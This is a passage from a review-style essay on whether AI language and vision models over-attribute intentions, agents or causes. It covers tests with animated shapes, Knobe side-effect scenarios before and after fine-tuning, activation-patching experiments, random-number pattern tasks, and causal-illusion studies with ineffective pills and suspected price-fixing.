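In one test, the models saw the frames in reverse order without being told. Their average intentionality score fell from 2.65 to 2.56 on the mental clips and from 0.98 to 0.81 on the random clips. The small drop isn't surprising, since nearly everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film backwards still described human actions, though their stories varied much more than those of people who watched it forwards. A clip in which one triangle coaxes another out of a box should tell a different story when reversed, so a description of the reversed clip should fit the original script less well. But the models' appropriateness score hardly changed, from 1.08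 to 1.06. They were probably responding to how the triangles were arranged and roughly how they moved, rather than following a sequence of events.

The other test gave the models a single frame from the middle of the clip. Intentionality scores fell to 1.96 on the mental clips but rose from 0.98 to 1.48 on the random clips, which show aimless movement. Appropriateness scores on the random clips fell from 2.19 to 1.00. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the models' language about minds comes from how the picture looks, and that the additional frames mainly reduce its use on the wrong clips.

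This is the study's closest result to a human-like false alarm, since the models described intentions that the evidence did not contain, but it is ambiguous. The prompt told the models that the picture was a frame from a short silent animation, and people usually make animations to show something happening, so guessing at a story was reasonable. No people described the single frames, so it is unknown whether they would have guessed less. The scores for the three types of clip also moved closer together, to 1.96, 1.98 and 1.48, as they would if the models could no longer tell the types apart.

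### Stills, judges and famous clips

Sixteen frames from a twenty-second film are more than a second apart, so they can miss a hesitation or a sudden turn, which may be what makes a triangle look sly. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models had median intentionality scores in the expected order, highest for mental clips and lowest for random clips. None did without the numbers. Some of the models' apparent failure to see intention was therefore difficulty in reading a grid of pictures as a film.

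Zhang and colleagues tested real video only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the nine models, and with only three clips. They compared the scores for its descriptions of the videos with the scores for its descriptions of several kinds of stills. Based on their reported numbers, intentionality scores for the sixteen-frame grid differed from those for video by about 0.74 points on average. If the error is similar for the other models, it could easily explain the excess of 0.42 points on the random clips, but not the shortfall of two points on the mental clips.

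The scoring has a similar margin of error. Before the main study, Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on fourteen published examples with known scores. The chosen judges came within half a point on every example, which counted as correct, but half a point is again more than the gap on the random clips. Nobody has checked the judges against human raters on the models' own descriptions, which may be wordier or more cautious than any of the examples.

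Zhang and colleagues caught one error in their own scoring. An early version of the judges' instructions included the average human score for each clip as an expected value, which would have pulled the models' scores towards the human ones. Removing it lowered the average score on the mental clips from 2.46 to 2.31. The median scores did not change when the researchers excluded every score a judge had given to a model from its own family.

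Psychologists have used these clips for a quarter of a century, and their papers describe the plots in detail. A model that recognised the triangles could therefore name the coaxing or the mocking without detecting it in the frames. This familiarity should raise scores on the mental clips, but those scores were low. On the random clips, a model might be more likely to describe intentions if it remembered that the animations test mind-reading, or less likely if it remembered that some of them show no intentions.

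Even the label "random" isn't perfectly reliable. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes a brain-imaging study of 1,049 adults who disagreed about whether some animations of this kind were social. Activity in brain areas linked with social behaviour matched what viewers thought they had seen more often than what the researchers had intended. If many people see an interaction in a random clip, a model that reports one too has either made the same mistake as people or picked up something the animators put in by accident. Averages over four clips can't distinguish these cases, but scores for each clip could if they showed models and people going wrong on the same ones.

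### Guessing the next move

Another way to test whether models see intentions that aren't there is to ask what will happen next, which avoids scoring free descriptions. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models*, adapted an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward devised for infants. In their videos, a girl, a dog or another animate figure walks to one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of the next scene. If a girl walked to a cake because she wanted it, she will go to its new place. In a matching set of videos, a pendulum knocks a ball towards one of the objects. The ball has no goal, so after the swap it should roll to the same place as before.

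Each kind of video allows one of the two errors. Sending the girl back to her old spot misses a goal. Sending the ball after its old object may give it a goal it can't have. Treger and Ullman report how often each answer was correct, and their figures can be rearranged to show how often people and models expected the figure or the ball to end up at the same object:

| Expected to end up at the same object | Girl, dog or other animate figure | Ball |
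|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |

Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from people on either kind of video. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the ball videos, expecting 94% of the balls to go back to the same place, but it did poorly on the animate figures because it expected the same of 63% of the girls and dogs. Judged on the ball videos alone, it would seem not to over-attribute intentions. Several other models were close to chance on both kinds of video.

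GPT-5.2 predicted the animate figures at least as well as people did, but it predicted that the ball would move toward its old object in 42% of trials, about twice as often as people. This pattern could arise because the model attributes goals too freely, or because it understands goals but is bad at predicting pendulums. All eight models could identify which figures were animate, with an average accuracy of 98%, so GPT-5.2 probably didn't mistake the ball for a creature. Treger and Ullman also had each model explain its choice. Checking those explanations for references to what the ball "wants" would help to decide between the two possibilities, but the published results cover only the choices.

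The models saw at most ten frames of each video, so this isn't a test of real film either. Unlike the triangles, the animate figures looked like girls and dogs, so a model could tell from their appearance alone that they were likely to have goals. Still, newer models expected animate figures to follow the object much more often than older ones in the same family. The rate was 35% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-5.2, and Qwen's rose from 48% to 85%. When a model misses intentions, the reason may just be that it is an older model.

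### Scenes in which the intentions are real

An earlier study, *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that a model's judgments of social scenes closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.79. The model and more than two thousand people rated 468 stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films, on 138 features such as personality traits, emotions and the quality of an interaction. Despite the title, the final results come from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

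That model also saw only stills, eight frames from each clip, along with a transcript of the speech. Stills are evidently enough for human-like judgments when they show faces and bodies and come with dialogue, but a viewer can learn very little from one frame of two triangles. So a model can do well on Hollywood clips and badly on triangles. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) fits this explanation. It reports that current models often fail to recognize a person's actions from only a set of dots moving with the joints, which people do easily.

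The match with human ratings is little evidence for or against over-attribution. The actors in films play people with intentions, so attributing a mind to them is hardly ever a mistake. Correlation also stays the same if a model's ratings are all too high by the same amount. If people rate the hostility of three scenes at 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates it at 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each of the model's ratings is four points higher. A test for over-attribution would have to compare the ratings themselves, preferably for scenes in which people see no hostility.

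The same gap affects newer experiments with shapes. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated videos in the style of Heider and Simmel in which two trapezoids push objects around, help each other or get in each other's way. A computer program gave each trapezoid a goal and simulated the physics, so every video has a right answer. People identified the trapezoids' relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time and their exact goals 78% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, and its judgments correlated with people's at less than 0.6. It had particular trouble when both trapezoids pulled on the same object with different goals.

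Ying and colleagues also built a program whose judgments were much closer to people's. It proposes goals, relationships and strengths for the two trapezoids, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulated paths with the real ones. It weights each explanation in proportion to e^(−β × error), so a smaller error gives more weight, and a larger β penalizes a poor fit more severely. After many rounds of proposing and comparing, it adds up the weights to get a probability for each goal. This method is sensible if the trapezoids have goals, but the program can't conclude that they have none, because that isn't one of its options. Shown two drifting triangles, it would still have to choose the goals that best fit their movement.

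The answer options limit what *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (Yun and Lu, 2025) can show in the same way. Yun and Lu showed 114 students 27 short animations of two triangles and asked them to pick the best of 27 labels for each. They gave GPT-4o the same task with sampled frames. The students spread their choices widely, while GPT-4o repeatedly chose a few labels, mainly "follow", "avoid" and "hug". This narrower vocabulary might help explain why models score low on the mental clips, since following and avoiding are very different from deceiving. But all 27 animations came from people acting out a social verb, and no label meant that the triangles had nothing to do with each other, since even "ignore" implies that one has noticed the other.

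### Putting the motion into words

No published study seems to have shown current models the full set of Frith-Happé clips as real video, or given them the movements as text. A text version would be particularly useful for studying inheritance, because base models that can't process images could read it. However, a description such as "The large triangle follows the small one" already implies a goal, so a model that continues with a chase is only building on the wording. A list of positions, such as where each triangle is every half second, avoids this problem but requires the model to do a good deal of geometry.

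An experimenter could check for that difficulty by also asking plain questions about the movement, such as which triangle was faster or whether they ever touched. Only models that answered these correctly would go on to describe the clips. Besides the random clips, the experiment would need control clips that closely resemble a real chase. For instance, delaying one triangle's path by several seconds keeps each triangle's movements the same but breaks the connection between them. If a model still reported a chase, it would be attributing an intention that wasn't there, and a failure to perceive the movement could not be the reason.

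## How models judge intention in written scenarios

Most work on how models judge intention uses text because written stories avoid the difficulty of reading movement from a few still frames, and because they let an experimenter keep a person's state of mind constant and change only the outcome.

### Telling the living from the lifeless

A model can mistake a lifeless thing for an agent only if it treats living and lifeless things differently, and even fairly old models do. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) gave seven chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, some tests that linguists had built for language models and others that psychologists had designed for people. In one test, the model had to choose the acceptable sentence from a pair such as "Beth scares Roger" and "A carriage scares Roger". GPT-4 matched or beat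 people, while the smaller models fell about 20 points short. Some of the items are odd, though, such as "Galileo is concealed by the horse", which counts as unacceptable even though a horse is alive and large enough to conceal a person.

Another test used 60 stories in which either a person or a lifeless thing plays a human role. In one, a granny chats with an apple pie about recipes and later tricks it. When people hear such a story, their brain activity shows surprise when the pie first appears, but by the third mention they react much as they would to a confectioner. Ranaldi and colleagues asked the models to rate their surprise from 0 to 30. The ratings for lifeless characters also started high and fell, but only the largest models rated them no more surprising than human characters by the third mention. A rating given on request is a weak substitute for a brain response. The probability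 the model assigned to the words would have been a better one, but some of the companies did not make those probabilities available.

A model that accepts the talking pie is not over-attributing, because the pie does talk in the story. These experiments show only that models can make the distinction that over-attribution would blur.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for that distinction inside four small open models. The study used pairs of sentence openings such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which suits a thing. A model passed a pair if it favoured nouns for people after the first opening and nouns for things after the second. The models passed 45–50% of 9,532 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. For the pairs that each model passed, under 2% of the internal connections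 in one model and 7–13% in the others were enough to reproduce at least 85% of the effect.

Those connections did not work as a general detector of living things. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the full models still chose correctly 84–94% of the time, but the selected connections alone did so only 5–52% of the time. The pairs that the models got wrong might reveal more about over-attribution, since a model that predicts that a person blinded the victim has chosen an agent where an object would also fit. But that prediction isn't necessarily an error, because people can blind victims too, and Punzo and colleagues left the failed pairs out of their analysis.

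The distinction also appears in Chinese. In *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025), most models correctly took the word *ziji* ("self") to refer only to a living being.

### The chairman and the environment

The best-studied test of how models judge intention comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In his 2003 story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the harm and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the program helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent. Only 23% of them said he had helped it intentionally.

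This is the Knobe effect, the tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is bad than when it is good. Knobe's study had only 78 participants, but *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) found an even larger difference in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, where 90.5% called the bad side effect intentional and 7.5% called the good one intentional. The effect may not appear everywhere, as a Persian-language replication, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, did not find it in an Iranian sample that read a variety of scenarios.

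Several chatbots have shown the effect in an extreme form. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, collected 100 answers to Knobe's story from each of four models. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional. Llama 2 showed a weaker difference. People disagree about the chairman, so such uniform answers are unlike human judgment. Knobe's story is also famous, so the models may have learned the usual answers along with it.

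Models' ratings can also depend on irrelevant details. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, asked GPT-3.5 how much praise the chairman deserved for helping the environment. In over 99% of runs it chose "a lot of praise". When they listed the same options in reverse order, it chose "no praise" in 96% of runs.

### Six models before and after fine-tuning

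Testing both base and fine-tuned models on many stories gives better evidence than using one famous story. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 short scenarios, 40 with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths.

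Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the 283 people in an earlier study that had used the scenarios. Raimondi and colleagues varied the randomness of the models' answers slightly between runs, to imitate differences between people. They first tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and then two smaller models and a larger one. The table gives the average ratings, with each model's size in billions of parameters after its name:

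| Model | Base, bad effect | Base, good effect | Base gap | Fine-tuned, bad effect | Fine-tuned, good effect | Fine-tuned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
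| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap was close to zero in every base model and much larger after fine-tuning. In another study, 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios and averaged 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models show about half the human effect, and the largest Gemma model shows nearly twice as much. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that models learn the bias during fine-tuning.

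### Replacing a layer's activations

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to find where in the network the bias arises. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every word, called activations, and the next layer builds on them. The base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same structure, so the activations of one fit into the other. The experiment worked like this:

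1. Give the same scenario to the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. Record the base model's activations at one layer.
3. Overwrite the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish the calculation and produce a rating.
5. Repeat this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap between bad and good side effects.
6. Do the same for every other layer, one at a time.

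Applying this method at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers and that the method can remove it without retraining.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because activations at a given layer include the effects of all the layers before it. Overwriting them therefore undoes the effect of fine-tuning on every layer up to that point. If the swap happens at layer 20, the model is in effect the base model for the first 20 layers and the fine-tuned model for the rest. If it happens near the last layer, hardly any of the fine-tuned model is left, and the gap should shrink towards the base model's own small gap wherever the bias came from. To show that a single layer holds the bias, an experimenter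 would have to replace only what that layer adds and leave the earlier layers' contributions in place.

A model could also reach a gap of zero without judging intentions fairly, for example by answering "5" to every scenario. The average ratings after the swap would settle this, but Raimondi and colleagues report only the gaps. Choosing the most effective layer also weakens the evidence, since the smallest of several dozen gaps is likely to be small.

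They checked whether the altered models still worked, using four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average scores fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, fell by almost 10 points, but gains on two other tests offset this in its average. On three of the four tests, the altered Mistral scored closer to the base model than to the fine-tuned one. The swap seems to have removed much of Mistral's fine-tuning along with the bias.

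### What the gap measures

After fine-tuning, the gap between intentionality ratings for bad and good side effects grew in every model. A greater readiness to call anything intentional can't explain the whole result, because a shift that raised all ratings equally would leave the gap unchanged. It may explain part of it, since ratings for good side effects also rose in five of the six models. Mistral's rose by 2.84 points for good effects and 4.45 for bad ones, so nearly two-thirds of the increase for bad effects was common to both. In Gemma 2 27B, ratings for good side effects fell from 4.44 to 3.76, while those for bad ones doubled.

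The shift may be more relevant to over-attribution than the gap. The three fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated good side effects between 6.09 and 6.55, whereas people averaged 4.47. These models attributed more intention than people did to someone who had said he didn't care about the benefit. This is only a hint, because the smallest and largest models were closer to people and the human average comes from a small group.

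The base models' small gaps are harder to interpret. Base models may not treat a request for a rating as an instruction, and the prompt that Raimondi and colleagues print doesn't explain what 0 and 10 stand for. Suppose a base model gave a meaningful rating one time in ten and a random number otherwise. Even if its meaningful ratings differed by 3 points, about as much as people's do, the measured gap would be only 0.3.

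The spread of the ratings is consistent with this. Whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2, so the average of 40 of them would vary between runs with a standard deviation of

3.2 / √40 ≈ 0.5.

In the base versions of the three main models, the averages varied by about 0.6, as much as random answers would. This comparison is rough because it assumes the 40 ratings in a run are independent, and some of the other models' figures are too large for that to be true.

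Some base models do show a gap, however. With 283 runs, the standard error of each gap in the three main models is about 0.05. Chance variation between runs could explain Mistral's gap of 0.06, but not the gaps of 0.24 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.51 in Gemma 2 9B. Pretraining may therefore have given these models a Knobe effect that their mostly random answers hid, and fine-tuning may have revealed it by teaching them to answer the question.

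Researchers could help tell these possibilities apart by showing the base models a few completed ratings first, or by comparing the probabilities the models assign to "intentionally" and "unintentionally" after each story. They could also swap the fine-tuning data between different base models, as researchers have done for other biases.

Even a clear Knobe effect might not be a mistake. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues describe a long dispute among philosophers about why people answer as they do. Some think that blame distorts people's judgment of what the chairman intended. Knobe himself argues that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, and others think that people assume things about the chairman's attitudes that the story doesn't state. If knowingly causing serious harm is enough to make the harm intentional, Bill did intentionally kill the babies, and a rating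 of 10 is correct. On that view, if there is any error, it might be that people rate good side effects as less intentional than they are.

The gap measures how much the outcome affects judgments of intention. It doesn't show which ratings are wrong or give a false-alarm rate.

### Force, effort and other people's minds

Other studies suggest that models give less weight than people do to what is in someone's mind. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, uses stories about a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort, which is the share of that strength they use. They succeed if their combined force is enough to lift the box.

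Suppose the box needs a force of 5. Ann has a strength of 10 and uses 20% of it, while Ben has a strength of 4 and uses 50%. Each exerts a force of 2, so they fail. They deserve the same blame if blame depends on force, but Ann deserves more if it depends on effort, because she used a smaller share of her strength.

Ann also deserves more blame if what matters is how easily each could have changed the result. She needed an effort of at least 30%, and about 88% of the higher effort levels open to her, from 20% to 100%, would have been enough:

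(100 − 30) / (100 − 20) ≈ 0.88.

Ben needed at least 75%, which makes his figure (100 − 75) / (100 − 50) = 0.5.

Xiang and colleagues gave 55 scenarios of this kind to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 and compared the answers with those of people from an earlier study. When two contestants exerted the same force, people blamed the stronger one, who had tried less, but the models blamed both about equally. When the contestants tried equally hard, people treated them alike, while the models blamed the weaker one more. A formula based only on force matched the models' answers best; GPT-4's correlations were 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. A formula combining actual effort with the effort each contestant could have made correlated with people's answers at about 0.9 for both failures and successes.

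Force also best explained the models' answers when they assigned bonuses instead of blame or credit. *Actual or counterfactual?*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, found the same for most of the ten models it tested from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The models differed from people mainly in how they judged failure. Larger models judged failure more as people do, although force usually remained the better explanation.

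Xiang and colleagues suggest that people care about effort because it shows how much someone wants to contribute, and that internet text may emphasize results more. This may be a difference in values more than in understanding. The prompts stated each contestant's effort as a number, so the models didn't have to infer a mental state, and a model can correctly identify that Ann barely tried without treating this as relevant to her share of the blame.

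Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues used *INTUIT*, a set of short stories with multiple-choice questions, to compare how well 147 people and four OpenAI models understood physical events and other people's minds. A computer program generated the stories from templates written by experts, so the models could not have memorised them. When a question required working out someone's intentions, accuracy fell by 10 to 28 percentage points more for all four models than for people. The models also lost more accuracy than people on questions about what objects do or are for. On questions about feelings, they gained 7 to 15 points relative to people.

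Lower accuracy could come from missing real intentions or from inferring ones that weren't there. INTUIT could separate these errors because each story has a control version, in which a changed detail makes a different one of the same four options correct. Counting how often a model still picks the option that involves an intention would give a false-alarm rate, but Prunty and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Some errors may also be unrelated to reasoning about minds. GPT-4o, for instance, answered only 59% of the questions about background knowledge correctly.

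These findings are compatible with a strong Knobe effect. In both versions of Knobe's story, the chairman has the same attitude and only the outcome differs. In the box-lifting game, force determines the outcome. A model whose judgments depend heavily on outcomes and little on what people want could therefore show a large Knobe effect and also ignore effort. This explanation is untested, since the studies used different models, but it means that a large Knobe effect doesn't have to come from over-attributing mental states.

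### Accidents

A more direct test would use sentences about actions that might have been accidents, such as Rosset's "He set the house on fire", which people more often judged intentional when they were hurried. No published study seems to have given these sentences to a language model. Rosset's results in people are disputed, but the sentences would still be useful because they separate intention from a bad outcome. Some would have to describe harmless or pleasant events, since the Knobe effect could otherwise produce the same answers.

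The question would also need careful wording. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that most models had difficulty recognising ambiguous sentences, and that some tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. Such a model would call the same fire deliberate if asked "Did he do it on purpose?" and accidental if asked "Was it an accident?". As with the pointy rocks, an experimenter could avoid asking a question by comparing the probabilities of different continuations. The experimenter would measure how likely each phrase is after "He set the house on fire", relative to its probability after a sentence that already states whether the fire was deliberate. If the model assumes intention, "to collect the insurance" should score higher on this measure than "by leaving a candle burning".

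## Whether models infer hidden agents or designers from patterns

Stories about chairmen and fires name the person involved, so a model only has to judge what that person intended. But people also suspect agents nobody has mentioned, and sometimes see a plan behind events that weren't planned. Inferring a plan from a pattern takes four steps, and a model that makes a mistake at one step may still get the next one right.

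Suppose a walker finds a row of stones in a field. If she notices that they form a line, she sees a pattern. If she thinks something lined them up, she infers a cause, which could be frost or running water. If she thinks a person or animal put them there, she infers an agent, who may only have been clearing the ground. If she thinks someone laid them out to mark a boundary, she infers a designer with a purpose. Most experiments with language models test whether they see a pattern or infer a cause. A few test whether they infer an agent, and hardly any test whether they infer a designer.

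### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave five models short series of whole numbers, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. A program had generated 100 of the 724 series at random. The models called these 100 series random only 12.8% of the time, gave a rule that fitted the numbers 14% of the time, and gave a rule that didn't fit about 73% of the time.

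However, the request implies that the series has a pattern. When Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could answer "random" if it found nothing significant, the share of "random" answers rose to 75.8%. Llama 3.3 went from 0% to 86% and GPT-4.1 from 5% to 83%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little, and it still gave false rules for 70% of the random series.

Most of the error therefore came from the question. People who set number puzzles normally have a rule in mind, so it is reasonable to guess that the person asking has one too. Any five numbers also fit some formula, so it isn't strictly false to say that random numbers follow a rule. A model is clearly wrong only when it states a rule that doesn't fit the numbers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did this, citing atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

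Ishikawa and colleagues also used o3 to judge the answers, and it rejected 48 of its own 100 answers about random series. They conclude that the model offers patterns it can recognise as wrong. But the judge's instructions included the rule behind each series, so o3 had more information when it judged than when it answered. No people took the test, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

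Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested both people and models, with about 100 people for each of three tasks. In one task, people and nine models read 39 statements about the behaviour of animals from two groups, then chose which group to recruit a teammate from. Good acts made up 69% of the statements for each group, 18 of 26 for the larger and 9 of 13 for the smaller. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, and the models 15%. Mai and colleagues interpret this as a false association between being common and being good.

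A slight preference for the larger group is not obviously a mistake, though. For someone who starts with no opinion about a group, a standard estimate of the chance that its next member behaves well is

(good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2).

This gives 19/28 ≈ 0.68 for the larger group and 10/15 ≈ 0.67 for the smaller one. A model that always picked the group with the slightly higher value would choose the larger one, so a forced choice can make a small preference look like a strong illusion.

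Mai and colleagues ran a control that partly answers this objection. They gave the larger group a slightly worse record, 16 good acts out of 24, for which the same formula gives 0.65. All four models in this control still chose the larger group most of the time. The amount of information seems to have influenced them too much, although a difference of two or three percentage points is easy to miss in a list of animal anecdotes. Models and people were closer in a similar task about investing in one of two companies, where models chose the smaller company 31% of the time and people chose it 40% of the time.

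### A pill that makes no difference

Seeing a cause where there is none is a different mistake, and psychologists have a standard test for it. Participants read about patients who did or didn't take a pill and did or didn't recover, and then rate how well the pill works. In a null contingency, recovery is equally common with and without the pill:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
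| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists measure the relationship as the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0.

Forty people took the pill and got better, but just as many recovered without it, so these records give no reason to think the pill works.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 null-contingency scenarios, in which a treatment made no difference to patients' outcomes. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients. Three models played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never gave the correct answer of 0, while Claude gave it in 4.6% of cases and Gemini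 in 20.5%.

The models rated invented treatments for invented diseases at least as highly as established drugs such as paracetamol. Knowledge of real medicine therefore doesn't explain these ratings, though it might lead a model to rate an established drug highly whatever the list said.

The scale probably explains part of the result. The only correct answer is at one end, so any rating that reflects uncertainty counts as an illusion. Carro and colleagues also labelled the midpoint "quite effective", but a model might use 50 to express uncertainty. Claude's median rating was 50. Every scenario was a null contingency, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have given higher ratings to a drug that works.

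The models also had to answer with a bare number, so they could not count patients in writing. Carro and colleagues' example list opens with a long run of patients who took the medicine and recovered, and they suggest that such an order could itself raise the ratings. They tested no human participants and decided that earlier human results were not a fair comparison, because the procedures differed. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model that could write out its working would only need to fill in the table above.

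The same three models looked much less biased in a task closer to ordinary writing. In an earlier paper, also called *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the models to write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between a first name and a company's share price. Claude's headlines claimed or suggested a cause 17.5% of the time, Gemini's 28.9% and GPT-4o mini's 35.4%. An earlier study found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. Headlines have to attract readers, so they don't necessarily reflect what a model or a press officer believes.

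The 2024 paper also included a test of superstition. The prompt described the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, then gave statements from two believers. In one, the bad luck had started before the mirror broke, and in the other it had a more ordinary explanation. The model then rated how likely bad luck was, given a broken mirror. Carro and colleagues count high ratings as causal illusions, but people have bad luck whether or not they break mirrors, so a better question would be whether breaking one makes bad luck more likely.

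Even a model that rated the useless pill at 100 would only be wrong about what caused the recoveries. Pills have no goals, and nothing in the scenarios suggests that anybody arranged who would recover. These experiments are evidence that models infer false causes, but treating them as evidence that models infer false agents requires a further assumption.

### Emails, promotions and price rises

Another of Mai and colleagues' tasks comes closer to testing for hidden agents. In one story, you work in an office where you can see how many emails people send. The day before a meeting about your promotion, emails between your boss and the coworker next to you increase sharply, and you don't get the promotion. In the other story, the families of three construction company owners all stay at the same bed and breakfast. Later, all three companies raise their prices, and you profit because you own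 shares in one of them. Participants rated to what extent the events might be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning "uncertain".

The models gave an average rating of 5.37, compared with 4.34 for people. Seven of the nine models gave clearly higher ratings than people, including GPT-5 at 5.54 and GPT-5.2 at 6.24. Llama 4 Scout had the highest average, 6.46, and a small DeepSeek model had the lowest, 4.14. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering roughly halved the gap with people.

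Mai and colleagues checked whether the models would see a connection in any story. In one control, the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions before the visits. In another, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay. Four models rated all three versions:

| Average rating | Evidence against a connection | Suggestive events only | Direct evidence of a connection |
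|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The models' ratings evidently depended on the evidence. But three of the models rated stories with a suggestive coincidence much closer to stories with direct evidence, such as a record of a meeting, than to stories with evidence against a connection.

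It is harder to say that these ratings are too high. Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the correct answer because nothing in the stories proves a connection, but evidence can make a connection likely without proving it. Competitors who meet privately and then all raise their prices give a standard reason to suspect price-fixing. Suppose one in ten such joint price rises comes from a secret agreement, and private meetings are thirty times as common before those rises as before the others. The odds of an agreement are then (1/9) × 30 ≈ 3.3, a probability of about 77%, and "somewhat likely" would be a fair answer. If the meetings are only five times as common, the probability falls to about 36%. The story doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

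Readers also know that somebody chose what to put in the story. Writers seldom mention a surge of emails unless it matters, and a model trained on a lot of fiction and journalism might well rely on that. The models' ratings are higher than people's, which is the best evidence so far that models suspect hidden coordination more readily than people do. But an experimenter would need stories with a known answer before calling the difference over-attribution. For example, a program could simulate many offices, make emails influence promotions in only some of them, and tell the model how many.

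The stories also mention the possible suspects, coworkers and company owners, who certainly exist and have goals. The model only has to infer whether they acted together or in secret. That is different from inferring an unseen agent from events alone, as someone does when they hear a floor creak and conclude that the house is haunted.

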